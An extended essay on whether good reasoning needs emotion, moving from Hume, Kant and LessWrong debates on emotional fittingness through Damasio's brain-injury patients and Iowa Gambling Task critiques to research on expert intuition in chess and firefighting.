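To set goals without emotion, reason must be able to move a person to act. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant imagines a ruler who threatens a man with immediate execution unless he gives false evidence against an honorable person. The man may not be sure he would refuse, but he will admit that he could. Kant concludes that knowing one's duty can outweigh even the love of life.

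Hume could answer that a calm passion motivates the man, perhaps an attachment to honesty or a horror of having killed an innocent person, and nothing in the example rules this out. Kant accepts that the man feels something, which he calls respect, but thinks that recognizing the moral law produces this feeling. Hume thinks the recognition can move the man only if he already has some passion for it to act on. We couldn't tell from the man's own report which came first. Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher who defends Kant, argued in 1986 that Hume's claim about motivation can't decide the matter alone. If some reasons don't depend on desire, then a rational person is someone whom they can move, so we must first ask whether there are any such reasons. This seems right, and it leaves Hume's account looking strongest for ordinary goals like eating fruit and most doubtful for moral ones.

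### Whether goals need feeling

Galef's main criticism of Spock is close to an argument of Hume's. In *Communicating rationality to the public* she describes a model in which a person starts with a goal, reason works out how to reach it, and emotion only interferes. She asks where the goal came from. Her answer is that people have goals because they feel good about some possible outcomes and bad about others. Someone who didn't care which outcome happened would have no reason to do anything, however well they reasoned. Even the goal of being rational depends on caring more about knowing the truth than about being ignorant.

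The expected-utility formula bears her out on caring. If someone values every outcome equally, U(outcome) is always the same number, *c*. The probabilities of an option's outcomes add up to 1, so

EU(option) = Σ P(outcome | option) × *c* = *c*

for every option. They all tie, and better forecasts can't break the tie, because they change only the probabilities.

*Spock's Dirty Little Secret*, a post on LessWrong, compares Spock with Kai, an undead assassin in the science-fiction series *Lexx* who comes closer to wanting nothing. Kai says that "the dead do not want anything" and mostly does what others ask of him, while Spock obviously loves Kirk and wants other Vulcans to accept him. Even Kai isn't a perfect example, since obeying a request rather than ignoring it treats one outcome as preferable.

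However, the expected utility formula includes preferences but not feelings, and it is easy to confuse the two. In *Spock is a Lie*, MacIver (2020) argues that emotions are how people assign value, on the grounds that good reasoning is useless to someone without preferences over outcomes. That reason is sound, but it shows only that people need preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who put expected utility on its modern footing in the 1940s, derived the formula from a few conditions on how a person ranks options, none of which concerns what the person feels. For instance, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.

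In the discussion of *Communicating rationality to the public*, a commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pressed this objection. He granted that emotions largely determine people's goals, but said that coming from an emotion isn't part of what makes something a goal, and that people can do things they don't want to do because they believe they should. In Kant's example from the *Groundwork*, a man who has always enjoyed helping others is so weighed down by grief that their troubles no longer touch him, but he still helps them because it is his duty. Another commenter pointed out that someone who lost their emotions after forming their goals might well keep those goals.

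Galef replied that she had been talking about human beings. She meant that people need emotions to form goals, and that rationality has no value to people without goals. This is a more modest claim than the talk suggested, and much easier to defend.

Another reply, probably her best, is that caring about something means being prone to different feelings depending on what happens to it, rather than having one feeling at one moment. A father who gets up at three in the morning to feed his baby may feel only tired, but he would be frightened if the baby stopped breathing and relieved when it started again. If he wouldn't feel anything whatever happened to the baby, it would be hard to believe that he cared about it, even if he never missed a feeding. Kant's grieving man fits this description too, since he has lost his sympathy but may still feel ashamed if he turns someone away.

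The British philosopher McGinn goes further in *Emotion and Logic*. He argues that people reason for a purpose, so reasoning needs a motive, such as a desire for the truth or pleasure in doing it well. He doubts that any conscious being could reason without emotion, and he thinks Spock is an emotional person of an unfamiliar kind, who quietly loves science. He may well be right about Spock. But his argument shows that a reasoner needs a motive, and he counts even mild interest as an emotion. If every motive is an emotion, nobody can reason without one. On the narrower definition, which requires some bodily change, a mild interest in finishing a crossword hardly qualifies.

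The argument about goals establishes that a rational agent must prefer some outcomes to others. People's preferences very plausibly grow mostly out of emotions, but that would be a fact about people and does not follow from the idea of reasoning. Experiments are needed to show whether people can still choose well when their emotions are dulled, and the best-known evidence comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients with brain damage.

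### Three ways to judge an emotion

Galef also thinks reason can examine the emotions that people's goals come from. She calls an emotion epistemically irrational if it rests on a false picture of the world, and instrumentally irrational if it makes a person worse off, as spite and envy often do. Guilt about an accident one could not have prevented is epistemically irrational, and so is despair at a situation one could improve.

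Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer who founded LessWrong, had made a similar argument on the site in "Feeling Rational" (2007). He observed that no theorem of probability requires anyone to look cold and expressionless. He judges an emotion by whether the thinking behind it leads to the truth. If a hot iron is approaching someone's face, fear is the right response and calm is a mistake, and the reverse is true if the iron is cool. A man who dreams that his dead brother is alive is happy until he wakes, but his sadness on waking is the rational feeling. Yudkowsky treats calm as one emotional state among others, no more reasonable by default than the rest. He also expects some people to feel more strongly as they become more rational, because they will stop avoiding facts that upset them.

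Yudkowsky's test conflates two questions that philosophers usually separate, whether an emotion matches the facts and whether the person has good grounds for it. The iron example is about the first, but in the same passage he says that his real objection is to bad ways of arriving at beliefs. A person who ducks away from a glowing iron that turns out to be a stage prop has excellent grounds for fear, even though the iron is harmless.

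An emotion is fitting if the view of the situation it implies is true. The Canadian philosopher Ronald de Sousa developed this idea in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), arguing that each kind of emotion has its own standard. Fear presents its object as dangerous and anger presents its object as a wrong, so a person can fear the wrong things roughly as they can believe the wrong things. An emotion is justified if the person has good grounds for the view it implies, and helpful if having it serves the person's goals.

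In an example from Galef, a woman is angry with her husband because he didn't ask how an important presentation at work had gone. Her anger is based on the belief that he knew how much it mattered to her and didn't bother to ask. Then she realizes that she never told him it was important. So her anger is not fitting, and it isn't justified either, because she had only assumed that he knew.

The verdict changes if the facts are slightly different. If she had sent him a message about the presentation that morning and it never arrived, her anger would be justified but still not fitting. If he had heard about it from her sister, remembered it, and couldn't be bothered to ask, her anger would be fitting even though she had no grounds for it. Whether the anger helps is a separate question. She might sulk and spoil the evening for both of them. Or she might snap at him, he might say that he had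 no idea, and from then on they might tell each other about their work. Her unfitting anger would then have done some good, though a plain question would probably have done as much.

She may still be annoyed after she sees her mistake, and it's worth her asking what about. Perhaps he never asks about her job. That would be a different complaint with different evidence, and anger about it could be fitting.

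In *Emotion and Choice* (1973), the American philosopher Robert Solomon defends a more extreme theory. He claims that people choose an emotion much as they choose a course of action, and that phrases such as "struck by jealousy" or "paralyzed by fear" are misleading. Solomon was right that people have more influence over their anger than these phrases suggest, since the wife in the example could have checked her assumption or stopped dwelling on it. But she couldn't have become angry simply by deciding to, the way she could decide to make tea. In this respect an emotion is more like a belief than an action, because people are responsible for how they arrive at their beliefs but can't adopt one at will.

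Emotions can help by directing attention. De Sousa pointed out that logic doesn't determine which of countless facts to consider, and he thought emotions do much of this selecting. A mother worried about her feverish child notices a faint rash she would otherwise have missed. This selection can also mislead, as when a jealous man notices only the evidence that his wife is lying.

### Fears that outlast the belief

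Fear of flying is a problem for any theory that identifies emotions with judgments, because many frightened passengers know and say that the plane is very unlikely to crash but remain terrified. Hume was too optimistic when he wrote that once people see that a belief is false, their passions give way "without any opposition". His example was a longing for a fruit that stops when one learns that it tastes bad, which does happen with some longings but not with many fears.

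The Stoics knew about such cases. Baltzly mentions a fear of dogs that persists even when the person knows that the dog in front of them is blind, sixteen years old and three-legged. The Stoics' explanation was that the mind flutters. On this view, someone who fears pigeons but thinks them harmless switches between judging a pigeon harmless and judging it dangerous, so fast that the fear seems to exist without the judgment that the pigeon is dangerous.

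If Chrysippus is right that a nervous passenger's opinion keeps switching, she should sometimes be willing to bet that the plane will crash. Yet she would almost certainly bet on a safe landing whenever she was asked. Chrysippus could say that the question itself brings back the correct judgment, but then it's hard to see what could count against his theory.

Many philosophers now compare such fears with visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. On this view, an emotion is more like a perception of value than a belief about it. The philosopher Bennett Helm objected that it is not irrational to keep seeing the lines as unequal, whereas a fear that persists against one's own judgment does seem to be a failure of reason. An article in Philosophy Now takes account of this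 by asking, among other things, whether an emotional response is consistent with what the person claims to believe.

Whichever account is right, these fears show that examining a person's beliefs isn't enough to tell whether her emotions are fitting. The passenger's beliefs are true and well grounded, but her fear is unfitting because it presents a safe flight as dangerous. She can still act rationally by boarding the plane frightened if she wants to see her grandchildren, and there are ways to change the fear over time.

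### Whether to judge emotions only by their effects

An emotion can fit the facts and still do harm. A climber stuck on a narrow ledge is right to be afraid, but the fear may kill her if it makes her legs shake. One of Yudkowsky's critics on LessWrong describes someone working to prevent a likely disaster. Sadness about it is warranted, but can make the person less productive and tempt them to pretend that the danger is smaller.

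This critic thinks that Yudkowsky made a category mistake. Truth and evidence are standards for beliefs, and an emotion isn't a belief. Probability theory doesn't require people to be expressionless or to feel sad when things get worse, so the only sensible question about an emotion is whether it helps. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared emotions to the hot water someone gets by mixing up the hot and cold taps. The hot water comes from a false belief, but nobody would call the water irrational.

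The comparison works only if an emotion is like the water, caused by a belief but not itself a view about anything. Hume thought so, and wrote that when he was angry, the anger no more referred to anything else than being thirsty, or sick, or more than five feet tall did. This is one of the weakest passages in his argument, because people are angry at somebody for something, and they can discover that the person didn't do it. No such discovery could show that someone's height was a mistake. Hume's description fits some moods better. Someone who wakes up gloomy about nothing in particular may have no view that could be false, and in that case it makes sense to ask only what the gloom does to them and how to get rid of it.

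When an emotion is about something, judging it only by its effects leaves out whether it fits that thing. A lonely man who is certain that a famous singer secretly loves him may be happier and work harder for now, but his joy is mistaken. In 2000, the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson made the converse point that it is a fallacy to infer that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it. A joke at a funeral can be funny even if laughing at it would be cruel. Likewise, the climber's fear may be disastrous even though the drop is dangerous.

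As some readers of the critic's post thought, the quarrel is largely over the word "rational", since Yudkowsky could agree that accurate sadness is sometimes a burden. But how a person should respond to an emotion depends on whether it is unfitting or fitting but harmful. If the wife's anger is unfitting, she should look at the facts again. If the climber's fear is fitting but harmful, looking at the facts again will make it worse, so she should steady her breathing and think about the next handhold. Another LessWrong writer discusses someone who is happy about losing a job despite believing that the loss is bad for them. The happiness may reflect something true, perhaps that the job was making them miserable. If it doesn't, they can still enjoy it as long as they keep looking for work.

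### Who counts as dispassionate

The economist Robin Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that strong emotions can be appropriate, but saw some wisdom in the usual expectation that they come with bias. That expectation is reasonable as a rule of thumb. Feminist philosophers have asked how people came to decide whose judgment is emotional.

In *The Man of Reason* (1984), the Australian philosopher Genevieve Lloyd argued that Western philosophers from the ancient Greeks on had repeatedly described reason as rising above things they associated with women, such as the body, the senses and feeling. Her most interesting case is Descartes, who meant his method of reasoning to be open to everyone, including women. But the method required long periods of thought withdrawn from practical life, which few women could have. Men could specialize in pure thinking while women looked after everything it left out.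 Lloyd did not conclude that truth is different for women. Her history gives a reason to be suspicious when people treat detachment as proof of good judgment, but it doesn't show that dispassionate reasoning is bad advice, since an ideal with a prejudiced past can still be sound.

Alison Jaggar argued in "Love and Knowledge" (1989) that the dispassionate investigator is a myth, because values and emotions influence which problems people study, what they notice and which explanations satisfy them. She also pointed out that societies tend to describe the groups with authority as rational and everyone else as emotional.

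Alison Jaggar's most original idea concerns outlaw emotions, feelings that conflict with what a society expects people to feel. When a manager jokes about a female employee's body, people expect her to be amused or flattered, but she may feel uncomfortable or angry instead. She may not be able to say what is wrong, and may even blame herself. If other women feel the same, they can begin to work out what is wrong with the joke and with how the office treats them. By de Sousa's standard, her anger was fitting even before she had an argument for it.

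But people also feel angry when nobody has wronged them. A man who resents having a female boss may feel wronged, and he too may find others who agree. So neither the strength of an outlaw emotion nor the number of people who share it shows that it is fitting. Jaggar accepted that emotions can be wrong, and thought the ones to trust were those characteristic of a society in which everyone could thrive. People disagree about what such a society would be like, so her test is hard to apply. Her argument does support treating an outlaw emotion as a reason to investigate.

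Jaggar's work also adds a social dimension to Hume's remark that people mistake calm passions for reason. Suppose a company pays its male engineers more than its female engineers for the same work, and the staff meet to discuss it. A man who benefits can probably talk about it calmly, while a woman who has just found out may be furious. Both have an interest in the outcome, but because he is calm, the others may mistake his interest for reason.

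## What brain injuries show about choosing without normal emotion

Damasio, who was then at the University of Iowa, thought some of his patients showed whether people can still choose well when their emotions are dulled. He had grown up with the advice that sound decisions come from a cool head. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he says he stopped believing this after meeting a patient who was as cool and intelligent as anyone could imagine but made one bad decision after another.

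### Elliot

The patient he describes most fully, whom he calls Elliot, was in his thirties and had been a good husband and father who worked for a business firm. Then a tumor grew above his nasal cavities to the size of a small orange and pressed on his frontal lobes from below. Surgeons removed it along with the brain tissue it had damaged. Most of the damage was in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the underside and inner surface of the frontal lobes, and was worse on the right.

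Elliot could still move, talk and remember as well as before, but he couldn't manage a day's work. If he had to sort a client's documents, he might spend the whole day reading one of them, or an afternoon deciding whether to sort them by date, size or relevance. His employer fired him, and so did later ones. He collected junk. He went into business with a disreputable partner, against the warnings of several friends, and lost all his savings. He divorced, married a woman his family and friends disapproved of, and divorced again.

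Damasio expected tests to reveal a subtle loss of intelligence, but they didn't. Elliot's IQ was in the superior range. He easily passed a card-sorting test with changing rules, which patients with frontal lobe damage usually fail, and he made sensible estimates when asked questions like "How many giraffes are there in New York City?" Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver then tested his social knowledge, asking what a man could do to keep his wife from getting angry about a flower pot he had broken, and what might happen if a bank teller handed someone too much money. Elliot did as well as healthy people or better. At the end of one session, after listing many workable options, he smiled and said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

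Elliot talked about the wreck of his life as though it had happened to somebody else, though Damasio took some time to notice this. Damasio felt that he suffered more from hearing these stories than Elliot did from telling them. Unlike Spock, who hides his emotions, Elliot "simply did not have any turmoil to hush," Damasio writes. After looking at pictures of burning houses and injured people in an experiment, Elliot said that subjects that used to stir him no longer did.

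Damasio later studied twelve patients with similar damage and found that all of them made bad decisions and had flat emotions. He suspects the same was true of Phineas Gage, whose character changed in the nineteenth century after an iron bar went through his frontal lobes, but admits that the records contain too little about what Gage felt.

Two problems can occur together without one causing the other. A stroke can take away both a person's speech and the use of their right arm, though neither loss causes the other. Likewise, the tissue damaged in Elliot's brain might support emotion and decision-making separately. Damasio himself raised another possibility, that Elliot couldn't keep his options in mind long enough to choose between them. To show that the missing emotion caused the bad decisions, Damasio needed a theory of how emotion helps people choose, and a way to test it.

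### The pen, the wallet and the appointment

In a 2011 talk, transcribed as *Communicating rationality to the public*, Galef tells a story about one of these patients. As the man was leaving, Damasio offered him a pen or a cheap wallet. He thought about it for about twenty minutes and took the wallet, but left a voicemail that evening asking whether he could come back the next day and swap it for the pen.

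In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio describes offering a patient with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex two possible dates for his next visit, only a few days apart. For most of half an hour, the patient listed reasons for and against each, including his other engagements and the likely weather. Damasio and his colleagues finally told him to come on the second date. "That's fine," he said, and he put his appointment book away and left. He didn't change his mind, and he seems not to have cared which date he got.

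The writer Jonah Lehrer told a version of the story on Radiolab's *Overcome By Emotion* (2010) in which Elliot himself spends half an hour choosing between a blue pen and a black one to sign a contract. Lehrer also said that Elliot moved back in with his parents, but Damasio says one of Elliot's siblings looked after him. One of the hosts then imagined 55 Spocks stuck in the cereal aisle of a supermarket. Galef may have heard her story from a different source, so the pen and wallet could be real, but Damasio's book supports only the gist.

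The popular versions also make these patients sound more indecisive than they were. Elliot dithered over documents, but he also rushed into marriage and several businesses. In *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy but not the speed*, Henri-Bhargava et al. (2012) studied fifteen patients making the simplest kind of choice, such as chocolate or vanilla, and found that the damage made their choices less accurate but no slower. (A choice of flavor is inaccurate if it goes against what the person otherwise prefers.) So a patient who takes half an hour over something trivial is probably not typical.

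Damasio uses the appointment to show "the limits of pure reason". He thinks that anyone else would soon have felt that the discussion was a ridiculous waste of time, and would have tossed a coin or let Damasio choose. Most people probably do stop that way. But the patient could also have reasoned that he should stop, since nothing he was likely to find out would make one date much better than the other. Someone who felt no impatience could still follow a rule such as "spend one minute on choices like this". So the patient's mistake was partly a failure of reasoning, though normal embarrassment would have prevented it.

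The day before, the same patient had driven to the laboratory over icy roads. A woman ahead of him skidded, braked in panic and went into a ditch. He drove calmly over the same patch of ice, and described the incident just as calmly when he arrived. Damasio thinks the patient's lack of a normal emotional reaction was a great advantage here, since most people would have had to stop themselves from braking.

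### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio's theory of how emotion helps people choose is called the somatic marker hypothesis, after the Greek word for body. Suppose that a woman once invested money with a charming acquaintance and lost it, and that another charming man now offers her an unusually high return. According to the hypothesis, the following happens:

1. When she lost the money, she felt terrible. Her brain stored a link between that kind of deal and that unpleasant bodily state.
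2. As she considers the new offer, the thought of losing her money comes to mind, perhaps only for an instant.
3. Her ventromedial prefrontal cortex uses the stored link to bring back something of the old bodily state. Sometimes the body itself doesn't change and the brain only imitates the state, which Damasio calls an "as if" loop.
4. She has a bad feeling about the offer, or loses interest in it without knowing why. This is the somatic marker. If such deals had gone well for her, it would be a pleasant feeling that drew her toward the offer.
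5. She turns the offer down at once, or looks at it much more carefully. Either way, she has fewer options left to deliberate about.

Someone with Elliot's injury would get as far as the second step. He could explain exactly how the deal might ruin him, but the thought of ruin wouldn't put him off.

The hypothesis is more modest than the advice to trust one's feelings. Damasio says that the markers "do not deliberate for us", and he expects ordinary reasoning to follow them in many cases. Markers can also favor an unpleasant choice. He argues that people put up with surgery, jogging or graduate school because the thought of the eventual benefit feels good enough to outweigh the misery. He accepts that markers can mislead, too. Most people fear flying more than driving, though driving between the same two cities is far more dangerous, and he attributes the greater fear to the emotional force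 of imagining a plane crash.

Damasio's main claim is that people need these signals to act on what they know, especially in their personal and social lives. His group began testing this by measuring skin conductance, which rises with the slight sweating that emotion causes. Healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere in the brain responded strongly to disturbing pictures. Patients with frontal damage showed no response, though they could describe what was horrible or sad about each picture.

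### The Iowa Gambling Task

Antoine Bechara, who worked with Damasio, wanted a test that was more like real life, so he invented a card game. The player gets a loan of $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards, A to D, and has to win as much as possible by turning over one card at a time from any deck. Every card pays something, and some cards also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know which cards these are, or that the game will end after 100 cards. The payoffs are as follows:

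| Decks | Every card pays | Penalties per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

Someone who took all 100 cards from A and B would lose $2,500, which is more than the loan, and someone who took them all from C and D would win $2,500. The decks in each pair differ only in how they spread the penalties. One of the bad decks has a single $1,250 penalty, while the other splits the same amount into several smaller ones.

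Damasio reports that healthy people tried all four decks and often liked A and B at first, but usually moved to C and D within about thirty cards. Patients with ventromedial damage turned over more and more cards from A and B until they ran out of money and had to borrow. Elliot played this way even though he called himself a cautious person, wanted to win, and could say at the end which decks were bad. When he played again months later with new cards, he made the same mistake.

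Two findings suggest that the patients did mind losing. After a penalty, they avoided the deck it came from, as healthy players did, but went back to it sooner. When Bechara reversed the game, so that every card carried a penalty and only some paid a reward, they played almost normally. Damasio concluded that they had "myopia for the future", meaning that they reacted to what was happening now but not to what was likely to happen later.

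The skin measurements fitted this idea. The patients' skin responded to wins and losses as healthy people's did, so they still had emotions. But after a while, healthy players also began to respond in the few seconds *before* taking a card from a bad deck, and these responses grew as the game went on. The patients never developed these early responses.

In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) then tested whether these responses came before the players understood the game. They measured skin conductance in healthy people and patients, and paused the game after 20 cards and then after every ten more to ask players what they knew. They chose patients who already had trouble making decisions, so the study can't show how often this kind of damage causes such trouble.

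*The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) summarizes the results by dividing the game into periods. From about the tenth card, healthy players had some losses but couldn't say which decks were good. By about the fiftieth they had a hunch, and by about the eightieth most of them could explain it. But they started to show the anticipatory responses, and to prefer the good decks, before they reported any hunch. Some healthy players never worked out how the game operated but played well anyway. Several patients did work it out, but they still chose the bad decks and showed no anticipatory response.

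These results were striking because they seemed to show that players needed feeling to play well and could do so even without knowledge. But the skin responses may have another explanation. Decks A and B have larger wins and losses, so a player who sweats before turning over one of their cards may be excited about the stakes rather than expecting to lose.

### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that healthy players had chosen well without knowing why. The original researchers had asked players two vague questions, what they knew about what was going on in the game and how they felt about it, so a player with a half-formed idea might not have mentioned it.

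Tiago Maia and James McClelland divided 40 Carnegie Mellon students into two groups of 20. One group answered the original questions. The other group rated each deck, named the one they would pick if they could use only one for the rest of the game, and estimated how much each deck paid, how often it carried a penalty and how large the average penalty was. From these estimates, the researchers could calculate the average result a player should expect from each deck. If a player said that a deck paid $100 a card and that one card in ten cost $1,250, the expected result was $100 − (1/10 × $1,250) = −$25 a card, which is the correct figure for the bad decks.

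Maia and McClelland also counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had paid best for that player so far. The order of the cards in each deck is fixed, and A and B are the best decks early in the game because their big penalties haven't arrived yet. A player who has only seen those decks pay has good reason to choose them, but the original scoring counts this as a mistake.

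The students who answered the original questions reproduced the original result. But at every interruption, most of the students who answered the detailed questions knew which decks had been best for them, and they reported this more reliably than they acted on it. Nearly every student who was choosing well could give figures that justified the choice. Of the few exceptions, one was playing more or less at random, and another gave sensible reasons for her preference but the wrong figures. Maia and McClelland also pointed out that the 1997 evidence that people chose well before they had any hunch was not statistically significant.

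Detailed questions might have taught the students something they wouldn't have noticed otherwise. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many cards they took from the good decks, though with 20 people in each group the study could have missed a small effect. It seems that players don't need unconscious signals to do well at this game, even if they have them.

Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis had never depended on unconscious guidance. They proposed that an emotional signal, conscious or not, helps people act on what they know. They said that the main evidence came from patients whose intelligence was largely intact but whose emotional reactions were impaired, and that the card game only added support. They also noted that several patients had worked out which decks were bad and chose them anyway. Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and had not measured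 skin conductance. Bechara and colleagues even took Maia and McClelland's results as support, because the healthy students' knowledge had also been better than their choices. This defense is reasonable, but in making it they gave up the most surprising claim of their 1997 paper, stated in its title, that people choose well before they know which strategy is better.

### The order of the cards

The patients may choose badly for a reason other than missing feelings about the future. Decks A and B start out well, so a player learns to like them and then has to unlearn that preference. Psychologists call this reversal learning, and some patients with ventromedial damage are bad at it even in very simple tasks.

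Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation in 2005 by changing the order of the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. The patients' difficulty largely disappeared. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they can't foresee losses, because the reordered game still required them to give up large immediate wins for a better result later. The result suggests that they had trouble giving up a first impression. Fellows and Farah also found that patients with damage to the outer side of the frontal lobes, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, did badly at the game. Bechara and colleagues accepted this and attributed it to problems with working memory, so a low score alone doesn't show that anything is wrong with a person's emotions.

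Bechara and colleagues replied to the objection about reversal by saying that many of their patients, including Elliot, do very well on the card-sorting test, which also requires people to give up a rule that used to work. They also argued that people need a "stop" signal to change course, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. The card-sorting point is strong, but the stop-signal argument is weaker, because if failures to reverse and failures to foresee are both explained by missing markers, it is hard to think of a bad choice by these patients that would count against the hypothesis.

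Healthy people often do poorly at the game too. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, a 2015 review, lists the variation in healthy players' strategies among the main criticisms of the evidence. The payoffs help explain the poor play. One of the bad decks has a single penalty in every ten cards. If the cards were in random order, half of the players who drew five of them would miss the penalty and be $500 ahead. Some players presumably also enjoy the risk, particularly with play money. Because many healthy people play like patients, the game is a poor test of whether any one person has brain damage, though the difference between the two groups may still be real.

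The same review reports that defenders consider none of the criticisms fatal and say that other evidence, including brain imaging and drug studies, supports the hypothesis. It also says that critics tend to assume that somatic markers must be unconscious or replace reasoning, though Damasio claims neither. A 2025 review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, is much more critical. It describes the hypothesis as a weakened version of the nineteenth-century James–Lange theory, in which emotional feelings depend on signals from the body, and calls the evidence against an important role for such signals "rather overwhelming". If the brain has already judged an option to be bad, it is unclear why that judgment would need to travel through the body before affecting the choice.

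Damasio's "as if" loop avoids this objection, since it lets the brain produce a marker without the body. But it also weakens his evidence, because if a marker can operate without any change in the body, the patients' flat skin recordings don't show that they lack markers. The broader claim, that people who feel little about an outcome will often fail to act on what they know about it, doesn't depend on whether the feeling begins in the body or in the brain.

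### A gamble worth taking

If patients like Elliot take risks that healthy people avoid, they should do better wherever healthy people are too cautious. *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, a 2005 paper by Shiv, Loewenstein, Bechara, Damasio and others, tested this. It started from the fact that most people refuse a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $150, although they would gain $25 on average.

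Each participant got $20 in play money, which they would later receive as a gift certificate. In each of 20 rounds, they could keep a dollar or invest it. If they invested, the experimenter tossed a coin, and they either lost the dollar or got $2.50. Investing was worth 0.5 × $2.50 = $1.25 on average, against $1 for keeping the money, so the best policy was to invest every time. Someone who did so had about a 13% chance of ending up with less than $20.

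The study compared 19 healthy people, 15 patients with damage to areas involved in emotion, and 7 patients with dorsolateral damage, whom the researchers treated as having normal emotions. Eight of the 15 had damage to the underside of the frontal lobes, as Elliot did. The others had damage to the amygdala, which is important for fear, or to areas on the right side of the brain that register the state of the body.

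| Group | Rounds invested | Rounds invested just after a loss | Average final amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to emotion areas | 83.7% | 85.2% | $25.70 |
| Healthy people | 57.6% | 40.5% | $22.80 |
| Dorsolateral damage | 60.7% | 37.1% | $20.07 |

All three groups invested often at the beginning. As the game went on, the healthy people and the patients with dorsolateral damage became more cautious, especially after a loss, even though losing one round doesn't affect the next coin toss. The patients with damage to emotion areas invested about equally often after a win and after a loss.

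How often people invested is better evidence than how much they earned, because part of the difference in earnings was due to luck. Each investment is worth 25 cents more than keeping the dollar, so people who invest in 57.6% of 20 rounds should end up with about $22.88 on average, and people who invest in 83.7% should end up with about $24.19. That gap of $1.31 is less than half the observed gap of $2.90. The patients with dorsolateral damage should have made slightly more than the healthy group, about $23.04, but they had bad luck and ended up with almost exactly what they would have had without investing.

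The groups were also small and specially selected. All 15 patients with damage to emotion areas had previously done badly on the Iowa Gambling Task, and all seven with dorsolateral damage had done well. Fellows and Farah found that patients with dorsolateral damage can also do badly on the task, so a different set of them might have behaved differently.

Shiv and colleagues suggest that the two games gave opposite results because the players knew the odds in only one of them. A player who knows the odds can calculate that investing is better, so a sinking feeling about the last toss adds nothing useful. But when the odds are unknown, a bad feeling about a deck may reflect more cards than anyone could keep track of. This explanation is sensible, but the games also differed in other ways, including the size of the losses, and the researchers said they didn't know whether knowing the odds was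 what made the difference.

The two sets of results are not fully consistent. Bechara and colleagues cite a statistical model of the card game indicating that patients with ventromedial damage rely too much on the most recent outcome. In the coin game, the patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes invested in 79.8% of rounds after a loss and 79.1% after a win, so the latest outcome hardly seems to have affected them. Perhaps such patients follow the latest result only when they have no other information to guide them, but neither study tested this.

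The coin game also doesn't show that these patients were better at judging investments, because it had no version in which investing was a bad idea. Someone who had carefully worked out the odds and someone who didn't care about losing money would have made the same choices. Elliot had put his savings into a scheme that friends told him to avoid, so in his case not caring seems the likelier explanation.

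## When trained intuition is accurate and when a formula beats it

A chess master has had about ten years to develop hunches, compared with a hundred cards for players in the Iowa Gambling Task, and the master's hunches are much better. Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist who studied chess players, thought that experience stores patterns in memory, and that a cue in a new situation brings back one of those patterns along with an answer. He wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists with very different attitudes to experts, accepted this definition in their joint paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009).

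On this account, an expert has a hunch in the same way that people recognize a face, and the hunch is only as good as the patterns the expert has learned.

### What chess masters remember

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how chess masters and weaker players choose a move. Masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, or fewer, and looked no further ahead. But they started with good moves, while weaker players spent much of their time working out the consequences of bad ones. De Groot thought Max Euwe, a world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

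De Groot also found that masters could look at a position for a few seconds and then rebuild it almost perfectly from memory. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each player looked for five seconds at positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board. On average the master put about 16 pieces back correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the researchers placed the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

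So the master did not have a better memory in general. People can hold only about five items in mind at once, but for a master each item can be a familiar group of four or five pieces, which Chase and Simon called a chunk. Similarly, a reader of English can remember a ten-word sentence after one glance but not fifty random letters. The master also complained that some positions looked "unreasonable". When the researchers switched to positions from master games, and avoided those in the middle of an exchange of pieces, his score rose from 62% to 81%.

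Chess experts recall random positions slightly better than weaker players do, although textbooks have often said that their advantage disappears entirely. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest players beat the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment, which had only one player at each level. The advantage is about one extra piece for every 400 points of chess rating, compared with about five on real positions. Gobet and Simon attribute it to the estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns that masters store, a few of which will turn up on a random board by chance. The advantage therefore supports the idea that experts rely on recognition.

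Remembering a position is different from choosing a good move in it. The memory tests show what masters have stored, and de Groot's comparison suggests that the moves they consider first come from this memory. They still calculate before playing one of those moves.

### How fire commanders decide

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, studied how people decide when they have no time to compare options. They interviewed 26 American fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a difficult incident, and the researchers identified 156 moments when the officer could have acted differently. They had expected the officers to weigh two options at such moments, but the officers compared options in only 18 cases. In 127, they recognized the situation as a familiar type and did what usually works, without considering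 anything else. Most did not feel that they had made a decision.

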